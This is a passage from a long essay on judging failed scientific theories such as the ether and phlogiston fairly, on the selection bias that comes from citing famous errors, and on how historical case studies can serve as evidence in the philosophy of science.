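Michelson first tried the round-trip test in 1881 and found no effect. He concluded that Fresnel's stationary ether was wrong and that Stokes's dragged ether was right. Janssen and Stachel call this conclusion too hasty because his experimental error was about half the size of the effect he was looking for. In 1886 he and Morley repeated Fizeau's experiment more accurately, confirmed Fresnel's fraction and decided that Fresnel had been right. Their more precise round-trip experiment of 1887 also found no effect, which left them with evidence against both accounts.

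The ether theory became more successful in some ways after that. In 1892 Lorentz derived Fresnel's fraction from electromagnetic theory without assuming that matter drags the ether, so the theory no longer needed a different amount of ether for each colour. George FitzGerald had suggested in 1889 that moving bodies contract, which accounted for the 1887 result. But Lorentz later had to add that forces, masses and the rates of processes also change with speed through the ether, in just the ways that would hide the motion.

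Einstein supplied the missing rival, special relativity, in 1905. In his theory the same changes depend on the relative speed of the observer and the object, and they follow from the structure of space and time, so the theory needs no ether. The historian Gerald Holton set out to dispel the popular story that Einstein devised it in response to the 1887 experiment. No new experiment quickly decided between Einstein and Lorentz either. Physicists did not agree on the results of measuring fast electrons until well into the 1910s, and those results fitted both men's predictions. Keeping the ether was therefore much easier to justify in 1890 than in 1920, when physicists could make the same predictions without it.

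Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, explains why experiments often come to seem crucial only decades later. After a defeat, a theory's supporters can produce a new version that makes new predictions, and if one of these succeeds, the theory can compete again. People recognise the defeat as decisive only when the theory does not recover in this way. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his double-slit experiment decided between waves and particles of light, but others agreed only after Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further. It took even longer, about 100 years, for others to accept Newton's claim that Kepler's discovery of elliptical planetary orbits was crucial evidence for Newton against Descartes.

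Waiting can be sensible because some apparent refutations turn out to be mistaken. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights were not, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school realised that atoms of one element can differ in weight yet react identically, so chemists had been weighing mixtures. A physicist in 1887 could likewise treat the failure to detect the Earth's motion as a puzzle to solve. The weakness of Lakatos's account is that it sets no time limit, so people can use it to excuse long delays.

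### A disputed case: phlogiston

Phlogiston is a harder case. By the 1780s chemists could choose between several phlogiston theories and the new chemistry of Antoine Lavoisier, in which burning substances take up oxygen. Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, finds it difficult to say which side fitted the evidence worse. Lavoisier thought that all acids contain oxygen, but nobody could extract any from what is now called hydrochloric acid. He also thought that the heat of burning comes out of oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without any gas around it. Henry Cavendish judged in 1784 that phlogiston explained the phenomena at least as well as Lavoisier's theory did. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, compared the theories topic by topic, using information that chemists of the time could have had, and found the case for the new chemistry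 overwhelming by 1790–91. They put the turning point in 1785, so Cavendish's judgement could have been defensible in 1784 even though it would not have been by 1791. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, replies to Chang that even if the experiments did not settle the matter, chemists had good reasons to trust Lavoisier's side, such as its members' track record and professional standing. He cites a count of French authors in which 69 had accepted the central claims by the end of the 1790s and only six had kept resisting after 1789. Trust is a legitimate reason, since no chemist could repeat every experiment, but converts who relied on it added little independent support. Historians who agree that phlogiston does not exist can still disagree about whether its defenders judged badly, because the answer depends on the date and on what counts as evidence.

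### Judging by present knowledge

Presentism means judging past science by what scientists believe now. The historian Herbert Butterfield criticized a broader version of this habit in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). He objected to historians who praised whoever had helped bring about the present and treated everyone else as an obstacle. In the history of science, an example is giving Lavoisier credit for being right without asking what reasons his opponents had.

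Ball (2015), in *Throwing the book at bad ideas*, criticises the physicist Steven Weinberg for writing in this way, such as when Weinberg complains that Descartes's muddled physics delayed the acceptance of Newton's in France. Ball replies that a theory can be good without being right, if it explains the observations without too many arbitrary assumptions. Conversely, he argues, if Newton had proposed that energy comes in small packets, as Max Planck did in 1900, Newton would have been right but would have had no reason to think so.

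Even so, historians sometimes need present knowledge, for example to work out what happened in an old experiment. Joseph Priestley insisted that a careful chemist who heated mercury calx (mercury oxide) would always find some "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide, while Lavoisier blamed contamination. Modern chemists know that pure mercury oxide gives off only oxygen and mercury vapour, so Lavoisier was right. But whether Priestley should have known this depends on the checks he could have made.

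The best defence of using present knowledge is that it lets historians compare how well a scientific community's methods of choosing theories worked. A historian can describe past methods without knowing the outcomes, but cannot tell which method worked better without knowing which of the chosen theories turned out to be right. This comparison requires many cases, however, and it does not show whether a particular person's belief was justified.

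### A procedure

A fair judgement of the people who believed a failed theory can go in this order:

1. Fix a date. "The nineteenth century" is too vague for the ether, and "the 1780s" is too vague for phlogiston.
2. List what specialists knew by then, for and against the theory, using documents from the time. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* describes how Douglas Freeman, a biographer of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, tried not to know about later events while he worked on each period. He presumably knew who surrendered, but historians can at least keep later evidence off the list.
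3. List the live rivals, meaning alternatives that somebody had actually worked out. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, attribute the early success of phlogiston partly to the lack of an adequate rival. Chemists already knew that metals gain weight when they turn to calx, which is awkward if they are losing phlogiston, but they had no better theory to switch to.
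4. Only then judge whether the belief was justified, and how much confidence the evidence allowed.

A criticism is fair if a well-informed person could have made it at the time. For example, Maxwell made an arithmetic error in his article when he estimated the stiffness of the ether at 843 units, about a billionth of that of steel. The editor of his collected papers corrected the figure to 966 using only the data Maxwell had given.

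## What do the famous cases leave out?

A historian could judge every believer in the ether fairly and still get a false picture of theories in general, because people cite only a few unusual theories as warnings. The table sorts theories by whether specialists accepted them and by how they have turned out. A theory counts as right if the things it describes exist and its description of them is at least roughly true.

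| | Right | Known to be wrong | Wrong, but nobody has found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The Sun is a star | Ether, phlogiston and caloric, along with errors that few people remember | Nobody can name an example |
| Rejected | Continental drift, until specialists changed their minds | The ether wind that D. C. Miller announced in 1925 | Ideas that specialists turned down untested and that would have failed |

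The famous cases are only the best-remembered of the theories that were accepted but wrong. Lavoisier's theory that all acids contain oxygen was also an accepted error, but people cite it much less often than phlogiston, perhaps because Lavoisier was on the winning side of the phlogiston dispute.

A list of famous errors leaves out accepted theories that held up, errors that specialists corrected within a few years and then forgot, and errors that nobody has discovered yet. Every theory that specialists accept today is either right or an undiscovered error.

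These omissions can distort the apparent error rate in opposite directions. Someone who divides the number of refuted theories by the number of all accepted theories will get too low a figure, because undiscovered errors count as successes. Most people go by impression, though, and famous failures make error seem more common. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff explains that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can remember or imagine it, so dwelling on failures makes them seem more frequent. Journalists and historians look for trouble rather than uneventful successes, such as an accident-free drive to the shops. Phlogiston comes to mind easily as a failed theory, but few people would think of the circulation of the blood as a successful one. Nobody knows how many errors remain undiscovered or how much fame inflates the impression, so a reader's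 sense of how often experts are wrong could be too high or too low.

### A thousand accepted theories

The missing theories matter just as much when someone uses famous errors to find warning signs. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the accepted theories that turned out to be wrong were elegant. The risk that an elegant theory is wrong still depends on what share of all accepted theories were wrong and what share of the right ones were elegant.

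| Wrong theories | Share of right theories that are elegant | Elegant and wrong | Elegant and right | Chance that an elegant theory is wrong | Chance that an inelegant theory is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 760 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 1% |
| 300 | 20% | 240 | 140 | 63% | 10% |

If 50 theories are wrong and the right ones are elegant as often as the wrong ones, at 80%, an elegant theory is no more likely to be wrong than an inelegant one. If only 20% of the right ones are elegant, elegance is a warning sign, because an elegant theory is about 13 times as likely to be wrong as an inelegant one. But more than four in five elegant theories are still right. An elegant theory is more likely to be wrong than right only in the case with 300 wrong theories.

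A writer who picked ten of the wrong theories at random would find about eight elegant ones in each of the three situations. The list would look the same whether elegance has no bearing on whether a theory is right or makes it more likely wrong than right.

The famous cases could be even more misleading if elegant failures make better stories. If only 40% of wrong theories were elegant, but each of those was six times as likely to become famous as an inelegant one, elegant theories would still make up 80% of the famous errors. With 50 wrong theories and 950 right ones, 80% of them elegant, 20 of the 780 elegant theories would be wrong (2.6%), compared with 30 of the 220 inelegant ones (13.6%). The famous cases would then make elegance look like a warning sign, even though elegant theories were less likely to be wrong.

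People make a similar mistake when the other cases are available to them. Fischhoff describes how people judging whether two things go together concentrate on the times when both occurred. Someone wondering whether cloud-seeding works, for example, notices the days when rain followed it. The dry days after seeding and the rainy days without it matter just as much but get less attention.

### What happened when a political scientist added the missing cases

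Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they ended in a certain way. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) showed how this had affected research on economic growth. Scholars trying to explain why some developing countries had grown so fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

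Geddes tested this on a much wider range of developing countries. She left out rich oil exporters, communist states, very small countries and those with long civil wars. She scored the rest from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where the government controlled or banned unions, or where workers faced severe violence. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982.

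Labour repression seemed to promote growth until Geddes included the countries that others had left out. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for only 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, because other differences between countries could be hiding a real effect.

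The East Asian result also shows that researchers can select on the outcome by accident. Countries in that region grew by 5.2% a year on average, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so a specialist on East Asia was mostly studying fast growers. Similarly, a historian who specialises in the invisible fluids of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century physics is mostly studying failures.

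Choosing when a story ends can have the same effect. Geddes's example is Albert Hirschman's account of inflation in Chile, which ended in 1961. Prices had risen by 33% in 1959 but by only 5% and 10% in the next two years, and Hirschman suggested that the country was learning to control inflation. Figures up to 1972 show no sign of this. Similarly, Prout's idea about atomic weights looks like a refuted theory if its history ends in 1860, but like a promising idea that chemists dismissed too soon if the history continues to Rutherford's school.

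### The opposite mistake: studying only survivors

Business books tend to make the opposite mistake by studying successful companies and ignoring failed ones. Denrell (2003) argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that this can make risky practices look profitable even when they are unrelated to performance.

Suppose 100 firms take big risks and 100 play safe. Half of the risk-takers make a 20% profit, while the other half make a 20% loss and close down. The cautious firms all break even. Both groups average zero, but anyone who looks only at the firms still in business will see risk-takers earning 20% and cautious firms earning nothing.

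Krakovsky (2004), in an article about this research, describes how Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support from sceptics. Denrell thought that people would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, because it takes persistence and persuasion to put a lot of other people's money into a bad project. When he asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also looked at failures, they said they hadn't, because they were interested in success.

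Persistence has an equally mixed record in science. Supporters of continental drift persisted despite fierce opposition, and Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston after most chemists had abandoned it. Someone who studied only successful theories might conclude that scientists should ignore their critics, while someone who studied only failed ones might conclude that stubbornness leads to error. Denrell also notes that people describe the same behaviour differently once they know the result, calling a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't. This makes it harder to see that successes and failures involved the same behaviour, even for someone who reads about both. The obvious remedy is to compare failures with similar successes, using descriptions written before the outcome was known.

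### Two kinds of mistake

Concentrating on famous errors also hides the drawbacks of avoiding them. In Fischhoff's example, any welfare system that makes mistakes will pay some people who do not qualify and refuse some who do. The public hears mostly about the cheats, but Fischhoff suggests asking whether there are too few stories of cheating, given how many people the system wrongly turns away. The two error rates depend on each other, on how accurately officials judge, and on how much money there is to distribute.

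Specialists face a similar trade-off when they decide which theories to accept. Suppose a field considers 1,000 new theories, of which 200 are right, and accepts 180 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones. About 18% of its accepted theories are wrong, and it misses 20 right ones. If it demanded more evidence, it might accept only 10 wrong theories but also only 120 right ones. About 8% of its accepted theories would then be wrong, but it would miss 80 right ones.

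Whether a stricter standard for accepting theories is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Acting on a wrong theory of bridge safety is worse than waiting a few years for a right one, but in a field where theories mainly guide the choice of the next experiment, missing a good one may do more harm. The ether and phlogiston support a stricter standard, while the long resistance to continental drift supports a looser one. A community that had never accepted a wrong theory would probably have rejected many good ones. Better evidence or judgement could reduce both kinds of mistake, but simply being more sceptical means accepting fewer wrong theories and rejecting more good ones.

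### What cases chosen by outcome can show

A single case can refute the claim that something never happens, regardless of why the case became famous. The ether theory correctly predicted the bright spot behind a disc even though the ether doesn't exist, so a surprising, successful prediction doesn't guarantee that the thing a theory describes exists.

*Thinking through Historical Cases*, an essay on how philosophers use the history of science, argues that history can also count against general theories of how science works. Its example is falsificationism, roughly the view that scientists give up a theory when a test contradicts it. This view has little historical support. But people still have to interpret the history. If scientists dropped a theory after a failed test, but only because a better theory was available, one philosopher may count this as support for falsificationism and another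 may not.

Failed theories are also the right cases for testing a claim that a condition is necessary, meaning that the outcome never happens without it. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, defends selection on the outcome for this purpose. Suppose someone claims that experts accept a wrong theory only if nobody has tested it. One accepted theory that passed tests and was still wrong, such as the ether theory, is enough to refute this claim. Right theories cannot refute it, whether or not anyone tested them.

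If no counterexample turns up, a few cases can be fairly strong evidence. Dion compares two hypotheses, that a feature is always present when the outcome occurs and that it is present only half the time, and starts by treating them as equally likely. After n cases in a row with the feature,

P(feature is necessary) = 1 / (1 + 0.5ⁿ)

This gives 67% after one case, 94% after four and 97% after five. But the result depends heavily on the second hypothesis. If the feature would be present 90% of the time anyway, reaching 95% confidence takes nearly 30 cases. That is a serious problem for many supposed warning signs. Almost every accepted theory has some results it cannot explain, so it is unsurprising that every famous error did too. Dion also calls for a random sample of the cases with the outcome, and a list that someone compiled to illustrate the feature is far from random.

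For this reason, he thinks Geddes's criticism of the research on growth may be wrong. Some of the scholars she criticised had called control of labour a prerequisite for growth, and fast-growing countries are the right cases for testing that claim. Her wider comparison is still evidence against the simpler claim that more repression brings more growth.

Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that pressure from other states, especially defeat in war, contributed to nearly all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol's theory required. She found seven serious defeats that were not followed by revolution within 20 years, one revolution that followed a defeat (Bolivia in 1952), and two revolutions that did not follow a defeat (Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979).

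If Skocpol meant that defeat always leads to revolution, the seven defeats without a revolution refute her. If she meant that revolution never happens without defeat, Mexico and Nicaragua are counterexamples, although Dion points out that a broader definition of foreign threat might reclassify them. But she may have meant only that defeat makes revolution more likely. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, calculates that revolution followed one defeat in eight, compared with at most about one in 18 of the 20-year periods without a defeat. That favours Skocpol only weakly, because the first figure depends on a single revolution. Sekhon still agrees with Geddes that Skocpol's choice of cases was a flaw, because she had not provided the data for this comparison. Most warnings that people draw from famous errors are also about what is likely, so they need the same sort of data.

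According to Seawright's *Beyond Mill*, other researchers disputed the early criticisms of selecting cases by their outcome, and specialists in qualitative methods no longer give those criticisms sustained attention. Researchers may disagree partly because they have different aims. Mahoney and Goertz observe that researchers who want to explain individual events usually choose cases where the event happened, whereas others want to estimate the average effect of a cause. Someone who uses the ether to argue that experts are often wrong is making a claim about a whole population, and a good study of one event is not enough to support it.

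Selection bias also matters when explaining a single event. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that researchers should worry about it even if they don't care whether their findings generalise. For example, a historian might say that physicists believed in the ether because it was elegant. This assumes that elegance makes physicists more likely to accept a theory, and elegant theories that they rejected would be evidence against that assumption.

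Case studies are most useful for discovering how errors happen. Geddes thinks cases chosen by outcome are ideal for working out the details of an event and suggesting possible causes, which researchers can then test on other cases. For example, physicists believed for years that weak interactions conserve parity, without having tested it. Physicists often extend a principle beyond the cases they have tested, and the history of parity alone cannot show how often this goes wrong. But it does suggest that specialists could check whether the evidence for a current theory comes from the same kind of case they want to apply it to.

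## Can historical cases be chosen so that they count as evidence?

Philosophers of science also use historical cases to support general claims, and they have argued for decades about whether this is legitimate. The best-known objection comes from Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*. Written out premise by premise, it runs:

1. Someone who supports a general claim about science with a historical case either picked the case because it fits the claim, or studied the case first and drew the claim from it.
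2. If they picked the case because it fits, it gives no real support, because they may have bent the history to make the point.
3. If they started with the case, the claim still lacks support, because it is unreasonable to generalise from one case, or even two or three.
4. Historical cases therefore do not support general claims about science.

Premise 2 applies to a writer who wants to show that experts are easily misled and thinks of the ether as an example. Premise 3 applies to a historian who studies the ether for ten years and concludes that physicists trust elegance too much.

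Premise 2 is right about examples picked to illustrate a point. The history of science is so large that almost any claim has examples. Faust and Meehl (2002), in *Using Meta-Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions*, point out that among tens of thousands of episodes, something that happens only 1% of the time will still happen hundreds of times.

Premise 3 is too strong, because a few randomly chosen cases can support a modest generalisation. For example, if three randomly chosen theories all have some feature, we can be 95% confident that at least 37% of theories have it. But historians hardly ever choose their cases at random.

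The first premise is the weakest, because there are other ways to choose a case. A researcher can pick one that looks likely to contradict the claim, follow a rule written down in advance, or choose at random.

Pitt also had a more radical worry, which Bolinska and Martin discuss in *Negotiating History*. He thought that the concepts and standards of science change so constantly that its history may have no general features. If so, we can learn nothing about present theories from the ether or any other past theory. Bolinska and Martin reply that some processes are more stable than others. A computer's circuits work the same way over a wide range of temperatures, while a small change in temperature can transform the weather. They expect history to contain both sorts of process, and think historians have to find out which ones are stable.

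### How often philosophers use case studies

If Pitt is right, the problem affects much of the philosophy of science. In *The Case Study Method in Philosophy of Science*, Mizrahi searched a large online archive of papers for the phrases "case study" and "case studies" in October 2019. At least one of the phrases appeared in 2,778 of 3,944 papers on general issues (70%) and in 3,095 of 4,659 papers on particular sciences (66%). In three leading journals, the share averaged between 40% and 48% over the years and was rising in all three.

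These figures probably overstate how often philosophers use cases as evidence, because a paper can contain the phrase for other reasons. Mizrahi checked three randomly chosen passages from each journal and from a series of conference proceedings, and judged all twelve to be genuine appeals to case studies. But in one, the authors say only that a case study would support their analysis, not that they have done one. Even if the true share were half as large, about a third of the papers in the archive would rely on case studies.

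### Replies to Pitt

Burian (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, answers that case studies reveal ways of working that standard philosophical accounts handle badly. These include exploratory experimentation and cooperation between sciences, which gives researchers several independent ways to study the same unobservable thing and helps them correct the biases of each discipline. Such cases can show that scientists sometimes work in these ways, but not how often the methods succeed. For example, Maxwell thought that optics and electricity provided independent evidence for the same medium, but that medium does not exist.

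In *Why the dilemma of case studies misses the point*, Scholl, Nickelsen and Räz accept that selection bias is a danger and propose explicit criteria for choosing cases. One is to look for hard cases, which seem likely to contradict the claim being tested. The ether is a hard case for the claim that experts accept false theories only through carelessness, because its supporters had good evidence. This case counts against the claim, although writers often cite the ether as an example of poor judgement. Scholl and colleagues admit that it is difficult to say what makes a case hard. Hard cases are also less useful against weaker claims, such as that carelessness is a common cause of error.

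They also recommend paradigm cases, which specialists already regard as typical of some aspect of science. In later work, Scholl and Räz give the example of Robert Boyle's air-pump experiments. So many people imitated these experiments that they are probably a fair guide to much of the experimental practice of the period. Nobody has similarly argued that the ether or phlogiston is typical of accepted theories.

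When a case fits a claim, Scholl and colleagues suggest then investigating how widely the claim applies, and when a case does not fit, asking whether the subject should be divided. For example, science may have several kinds of explanation, and each would look like a counterexample to accounts of the others. Their advice is sensible, but anyone can save a claim by dividing the subject after every counterexample. The revised claim should therefore be tested on new cases that played no part in the revision.

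### How a case becomes canonical

Bolinska and Martin propose a different test. They call a case canonical for a particular question if the factors the question is about largely explain how the case turned out. This requires that the factors helped to cause the outcome, that they could plausibly have been different, and that the outcome would have changed if they had been.

Their main example is the eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson reported that the Sun's gravity bends starlight as Einstein had predicted. Critics later pointed out that the two had discarded some of their data. Some historians suggested that Eddington, a pacifist, wanted to repair scientific relations with Germany after the war. If Eddington would have reported the same result whatever the photographs showed, the episode can't teach us much about how scientists reason from evidence. More recently, Daniel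 Kennefick has argued that Eddington and Dyson knew their instruments well and had good reasons to distrust the data they discarded. If Kennefick is right, the case is canonical for questions about evidence.

By this test, the ether is poor evidence that elegance misleads physicists. It would be good evidence only if physicists would have rejected a less elegant ether, but Maxwell's article gave them plenty of other reasons to believe in it.

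The test deals with part of Pitt's dilemma by making historians and philosophers check the story against the sources. But even a perfectly understood case may be unusual. In a later article, *The tragedy of the canon* (Bolinska and Martin 2021), the same authors examine how the standard cases became standard. Philosophers pick examples that suit their arguments, and later philosophers reuse them because they are familiar. The earliest examples in a debate have a lasting advantage, as do those that feature famous scientists or make good stories. Nobody chose the resulting collection to be representative. It contains too many scientific revolutions and too little routine work, and for a long time most of it came from physics. Bolinska and Martin compare this bias to psychology's reliance on American university students, and ask for more studies of "boring science".

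The bright spot behind a disc was a surprising prediction that came true, but it is weak evidence about what persuaded physicists to accept the wave theory of light. In the usual account, its discovery won them over, but the philosopher John Worrall went back to the sources in 1989 and found otherwise. Fresnel had only one competitor for the prize, whose entry was mediocre, and the committee's supporters of the particle theory did not change their minds for some time. The committee was most impressed by how well Fresnel's theory explained the diffraction of light at a straight edge, which physicists already knew about.

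The ether was already a stock example in the 1840s, when John Stuart Mill and William Whewell were arguing about the value of successful predictions. Philosophers therefore knew the case well long before physicists abandoned the theory, which may be partly why people now use the ether as an example of error.

### Comparing failed theories with successful ones

Medical researchers have a similar problem with rare diseases, because a few striking cases can suggest a cause but cannot confirm it. According to a dictionary of public health that Mizrahi quotes, doctors described a series of young women with vaginal cancer before epidemiologists studied the link with diethylstilbestrol, a drug the women had been exposed to before birth.

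One way to follow up such a suspicion is a case-control study. Researchers compare people who have the disease with similar people who do not, and check how often each group was exposed to the suspected cause. The same design would work for a warning sign in theories:

1. Define the population, such as theories that specialists accepted between 1800 and 1950, and define the sign.
2. Draw 50 theories at random from those that later failed.
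3. Match each with a theory from the same field, accepted at about the same date, that has held up.
4. Ask people who don't know the outcomes to check whether each theory had the sign when specialists accepted it.
5. Compare the two groups.

Suppose these are the results:

| | Failed | Held up |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 40 | 10 |
| Sign absent | 10 | 40 |

The odds that a failed theory had the sign are 40 to 10, or 4. For theories that held up, they are 10 to 40, or 0.25. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

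odds ratio = (40/10) / (10/40) = 16

The odds of failure are also 16 times as high for theories with the sign as for theories without it, whatever share of accepted theories fail. If 5% fail, there are 19 successful theories for every failed one, so the "held up" column should be 19 times as large, with 190 theories that have the sign and 760 that don't. (40/10) / (190/760) is still 16, because multiplying both numbers in a column by the same amount doesn't change their ratio.

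For the same reason, the study cannot be used to estimate the base rate. Half the theories in the sample failed because the researchers chose 50 failures and 50 successes, and they would get the same table whether failure was rare or common. Calculating the chance that a theory with the sign is wrong requires a base rate from another source. The rates here, 80% and 20%, are the same as in the earlier example about elegance, where 5% of accepted theories were wrong and an elegant one had a 17% chance of being wrong. With a base rate of 1%, that chance would be only 4%, so a theory may still be very likely to be right even if it has a sign with a large odds ratio.

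Matching by field and date prevents some false alarms. If physicists liked elegant theories more than other scientists did, and also happened to accept more wrong theories, elegance would appear to predict failure even if it made no difference within physics. Researchers should also compare the matched theories pair by pair, dividing the number of pairs in which only the failed theory had the sign by the number in which only the successful one did. The totals in the table could come from 32 pairs of the first type and two of the second, which would give 16 again, or from 40 and 10, which would give only 4.

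A small sample also limits what the cases can show. If we ignore the matching, 50 theories of each type give a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 6 to 43. With ten of each in the same proportions, the interval would be about 1.8 to 143. So even a well-chosen list of ten failures and ten successes could show little more than that the sign is associated with failure.

The hardest part would be finding the failed theories. If the researchers took them from a list of famous errors, their results would reflect what makes a failure famous as well as what makes a theory fail. Some theories that have held up so far are also wrong, but nobody has discovered the error yet. If these have the sign about as often as the known failures do, counting them as successes will make the odds ratio look smaller than it is.

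### Sampling theories at random

A random sample of all accepted theories, whatever became of them, would supply the base rate as well. The psychologist Paul Meehl proposed something like this in *Cliometric Metatheory* and developed the idea with David Faust. Meehl started from the premise that the connection between scientists' methods and their success is statistical, because good methods sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes work. Examples chosen to support a view of science therefore don't show what usually happens. Followers of Karl Popper can cite theories that scientists dropped soon after a failed test, and followers of Paul Feyerabend can cite Prout's idea about atomic weights, which recovered after its apparent refutation.

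Faust and Meehl would sample episodes from the history of science, score each theory on a range of features and compare the scores with the theory's long-run fate. The features might include simplicity, breadth, elegance and success with risky predictions. They suggest a formula for the last of these:

score = 1 − (error in the prediction / range of plausible results)

If the plausible results spanned 100 units and the prediction was off by 2, the score would be 0.98. If they spanned only 4 units, the same error would give a score of 0.5. Statistical methods would then show which features predict survival, how much weight to give each, and whether some matter only in combination with others.

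Faust and Meehl want a formula to do the weighing because people are bad at it. They describe a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsy slides from patients who later died. The doctors rated several features of each slide and the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were unrelated to how long the patients survived, but a statistical combination of some of the feature ratings predicted survival with modest accuracy. Historians might likewise notice the right features of a theory and still combine them badly.

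A study like this needs many theories, and there are few as grand as Darwin's or Einstein's. Faust and Meehl recommend using small theories in narrow fields; there may be hundreds about digestion and thousands about human genetic mutation. These would provide a large sample, but the results might not apply to theories as broad as that of the ether.

A random sample also has to be much larger than a case-control sample. If 5% of accepted theories fail, researchers would need about 1,000 theories to get 50 failures, compared with 100 theories in the design above. They would also need a list to sample from, but nobody has a complete list of accepted theories, and modern textbooks leave out most of the forgotten ones. Faust and Meehl mostly described what such studies could do, though Mizrahi has since used a random sample of theories for a narrower purpose.

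### An attempt to test many claims

The most ambitious attempt to test claims about science against history took place at Virginia Polytechnic Institute in the 1980s. Larry Laudan and his colleagues collected about 250 claims about scientific change from the work of Kuhn, Feyerabend, Lakatos and Laudan himself. One claim, from Kuhn, was that when a field's guiding assumptions run into difficulties, scientists blame their own skill rather than the assumptions. Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan then commissioned tests of 32 of the claims and published the tests in *Scrutinizing Science* (1988). The tests used historical episodes including Galileo's support for Copernicus and Newton's rejection of a mechanical ether.

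The editors concluded that large-scale guiding assumptions exist and are important in the physical sciences. They found no good basis for the claims that successful new predictions are especially important or that results a theory cannot explain matter little. Their conclusion about predictions agrees with Worrall's findings on the bright spot.

The project improved on picking examples to suit an argument, because the team wrote down the claims before testing them, but it still had serious weaknesses. In the seminar notes *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, Perry (2022) points out that all the cases came from the physical sciences and that only one author worked on each. Perry also reports Thomas Nickles's objection that the most useful scientific methods nearly always depend on the context. If Nickles is right, the same claim could be true of one field and false of another,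 and a verdict on science as a whole would hide the difference.

The main criticism in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science* (McAllister 2018) is that the project used the wrong method for its questions. Nearly all 32 claims were about how one quantity varies with another, which a detailed study of one episode cannot test. One claim was that younger scientists switch to a new theory first and only a few elderly ones hold out. Joseph Priestley's loyalty to phlogiston fits this claim, but a field where age made no difference could also have an elderly holdout.

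One contributor, C. E. Perrin, did use a suitable method. He recorded the ages of 69 French chemists in 1785 and the earliest evidence that each had adopted the main parts of Lavoisier's theory. He concluded that the claim about younger scientists was wrong. Perrin was following an earlier study by David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond of how 67 British scientists responded to Darwin's theory of evolution. Those who had accepted evolution by 1869 were on average 39.6 years old when Darwin published his theory in 1859, while those who had not were 48.1. But age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, and among those who changed their minds, older scientists were as quick as younger ones.

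Like Geddes, McAllister values case studies for suggesting hypotheses. He replies that Pitt criticised case studies for failing at a job they were never meant to do. His example is John Snow's investigation of cholera in London in the 1850s. Snow began by studying a few people closely. He noticed that the disease seemed to attack the digestive system first, and that few residents of buildings with a private water supply fell ill. He suspected contaminated water and tested the idea by comparing cholera rates across many households with different water sources.

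On this view, testing whether successful theories tend to be true also requires a broad sample. A list of successful but false theories could consist entirely of exceptions, even if success and truth usually go together. McAllister admits that scoring theories for success and truth is harder than looking up scientists' ages. He replies that any argument from history depends on such judgements, and that a quantitative study at least makes people state them.

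Crude scores may be good enough if the effect is large. Hull, in *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science*, compares the problem to working out whether dinosaurs were warm-blooded. Among living animals, there are about 50 prey for each warm-blooded predator but only about five for each cold-blooded one. The difference is so large that even an incomplete fossil record might settle the question. In the case-control example, if coders were wrong about the sign for one theory in ten, the odds ratio would fall from 16 to about 8, which is still strong. Miscoding is more serious when the coders know which theories failed, because their mistakes may all favour the hypothesis.

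### Rules for a smaller study

Few writers will ever study 100 theories, but they can make even a short list of cases much better evidence.

A writer who wants historical cases to count as evidence should fix the selection rule before looking at any cases. One possible rule is to include every theory that a particular textbook of 1850 presents as established. Anyone can then check whether the writer followed it. A rule like this also brings in successful theories, whereas a writer who starts with failures has to find comparable successes separately.

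The people who code a theory's features should not know how it turned out. Coders will already know what happened to the ether, but for a less famous theory, an assistant could select passages written before its fate was clear and remove the names. Two people should code each theory independently and report how often they disagreed. They should also record facts and leave judgments about causes for later. Meehl gives the example of a study of depressed adults that records whether each lost a parent in childhood, without deciding in each case whether the loss caused the depression. For parity conservation, a coder would record whether anyone had tested it in weak interactions by 1955, not whether physicists had been complacent.

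Finally, writers should report the cases that do not fit their lesson. Someone who cites the ether as a warning against believing in things that nobody has directly detected should also mention atoms, which turned out to exist.

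## Does a record of successful but false theories show that current theories are false?

Physicists in 1880 inferred both atoms and the ether from the success of theories that used them, but only atoms turned out to exist. Laudan points out that ether theories had been more successful than atomic theories for much of the nineteenth century. Some philosophers conclude from science's record that current theories are probably true because they work so well, while others conclude that they are probably false because so many earlier theories worked well and were false. Both conclusions depend on how many of the theories scientists consider are true, which nobody knows.

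### The no-miracles argument

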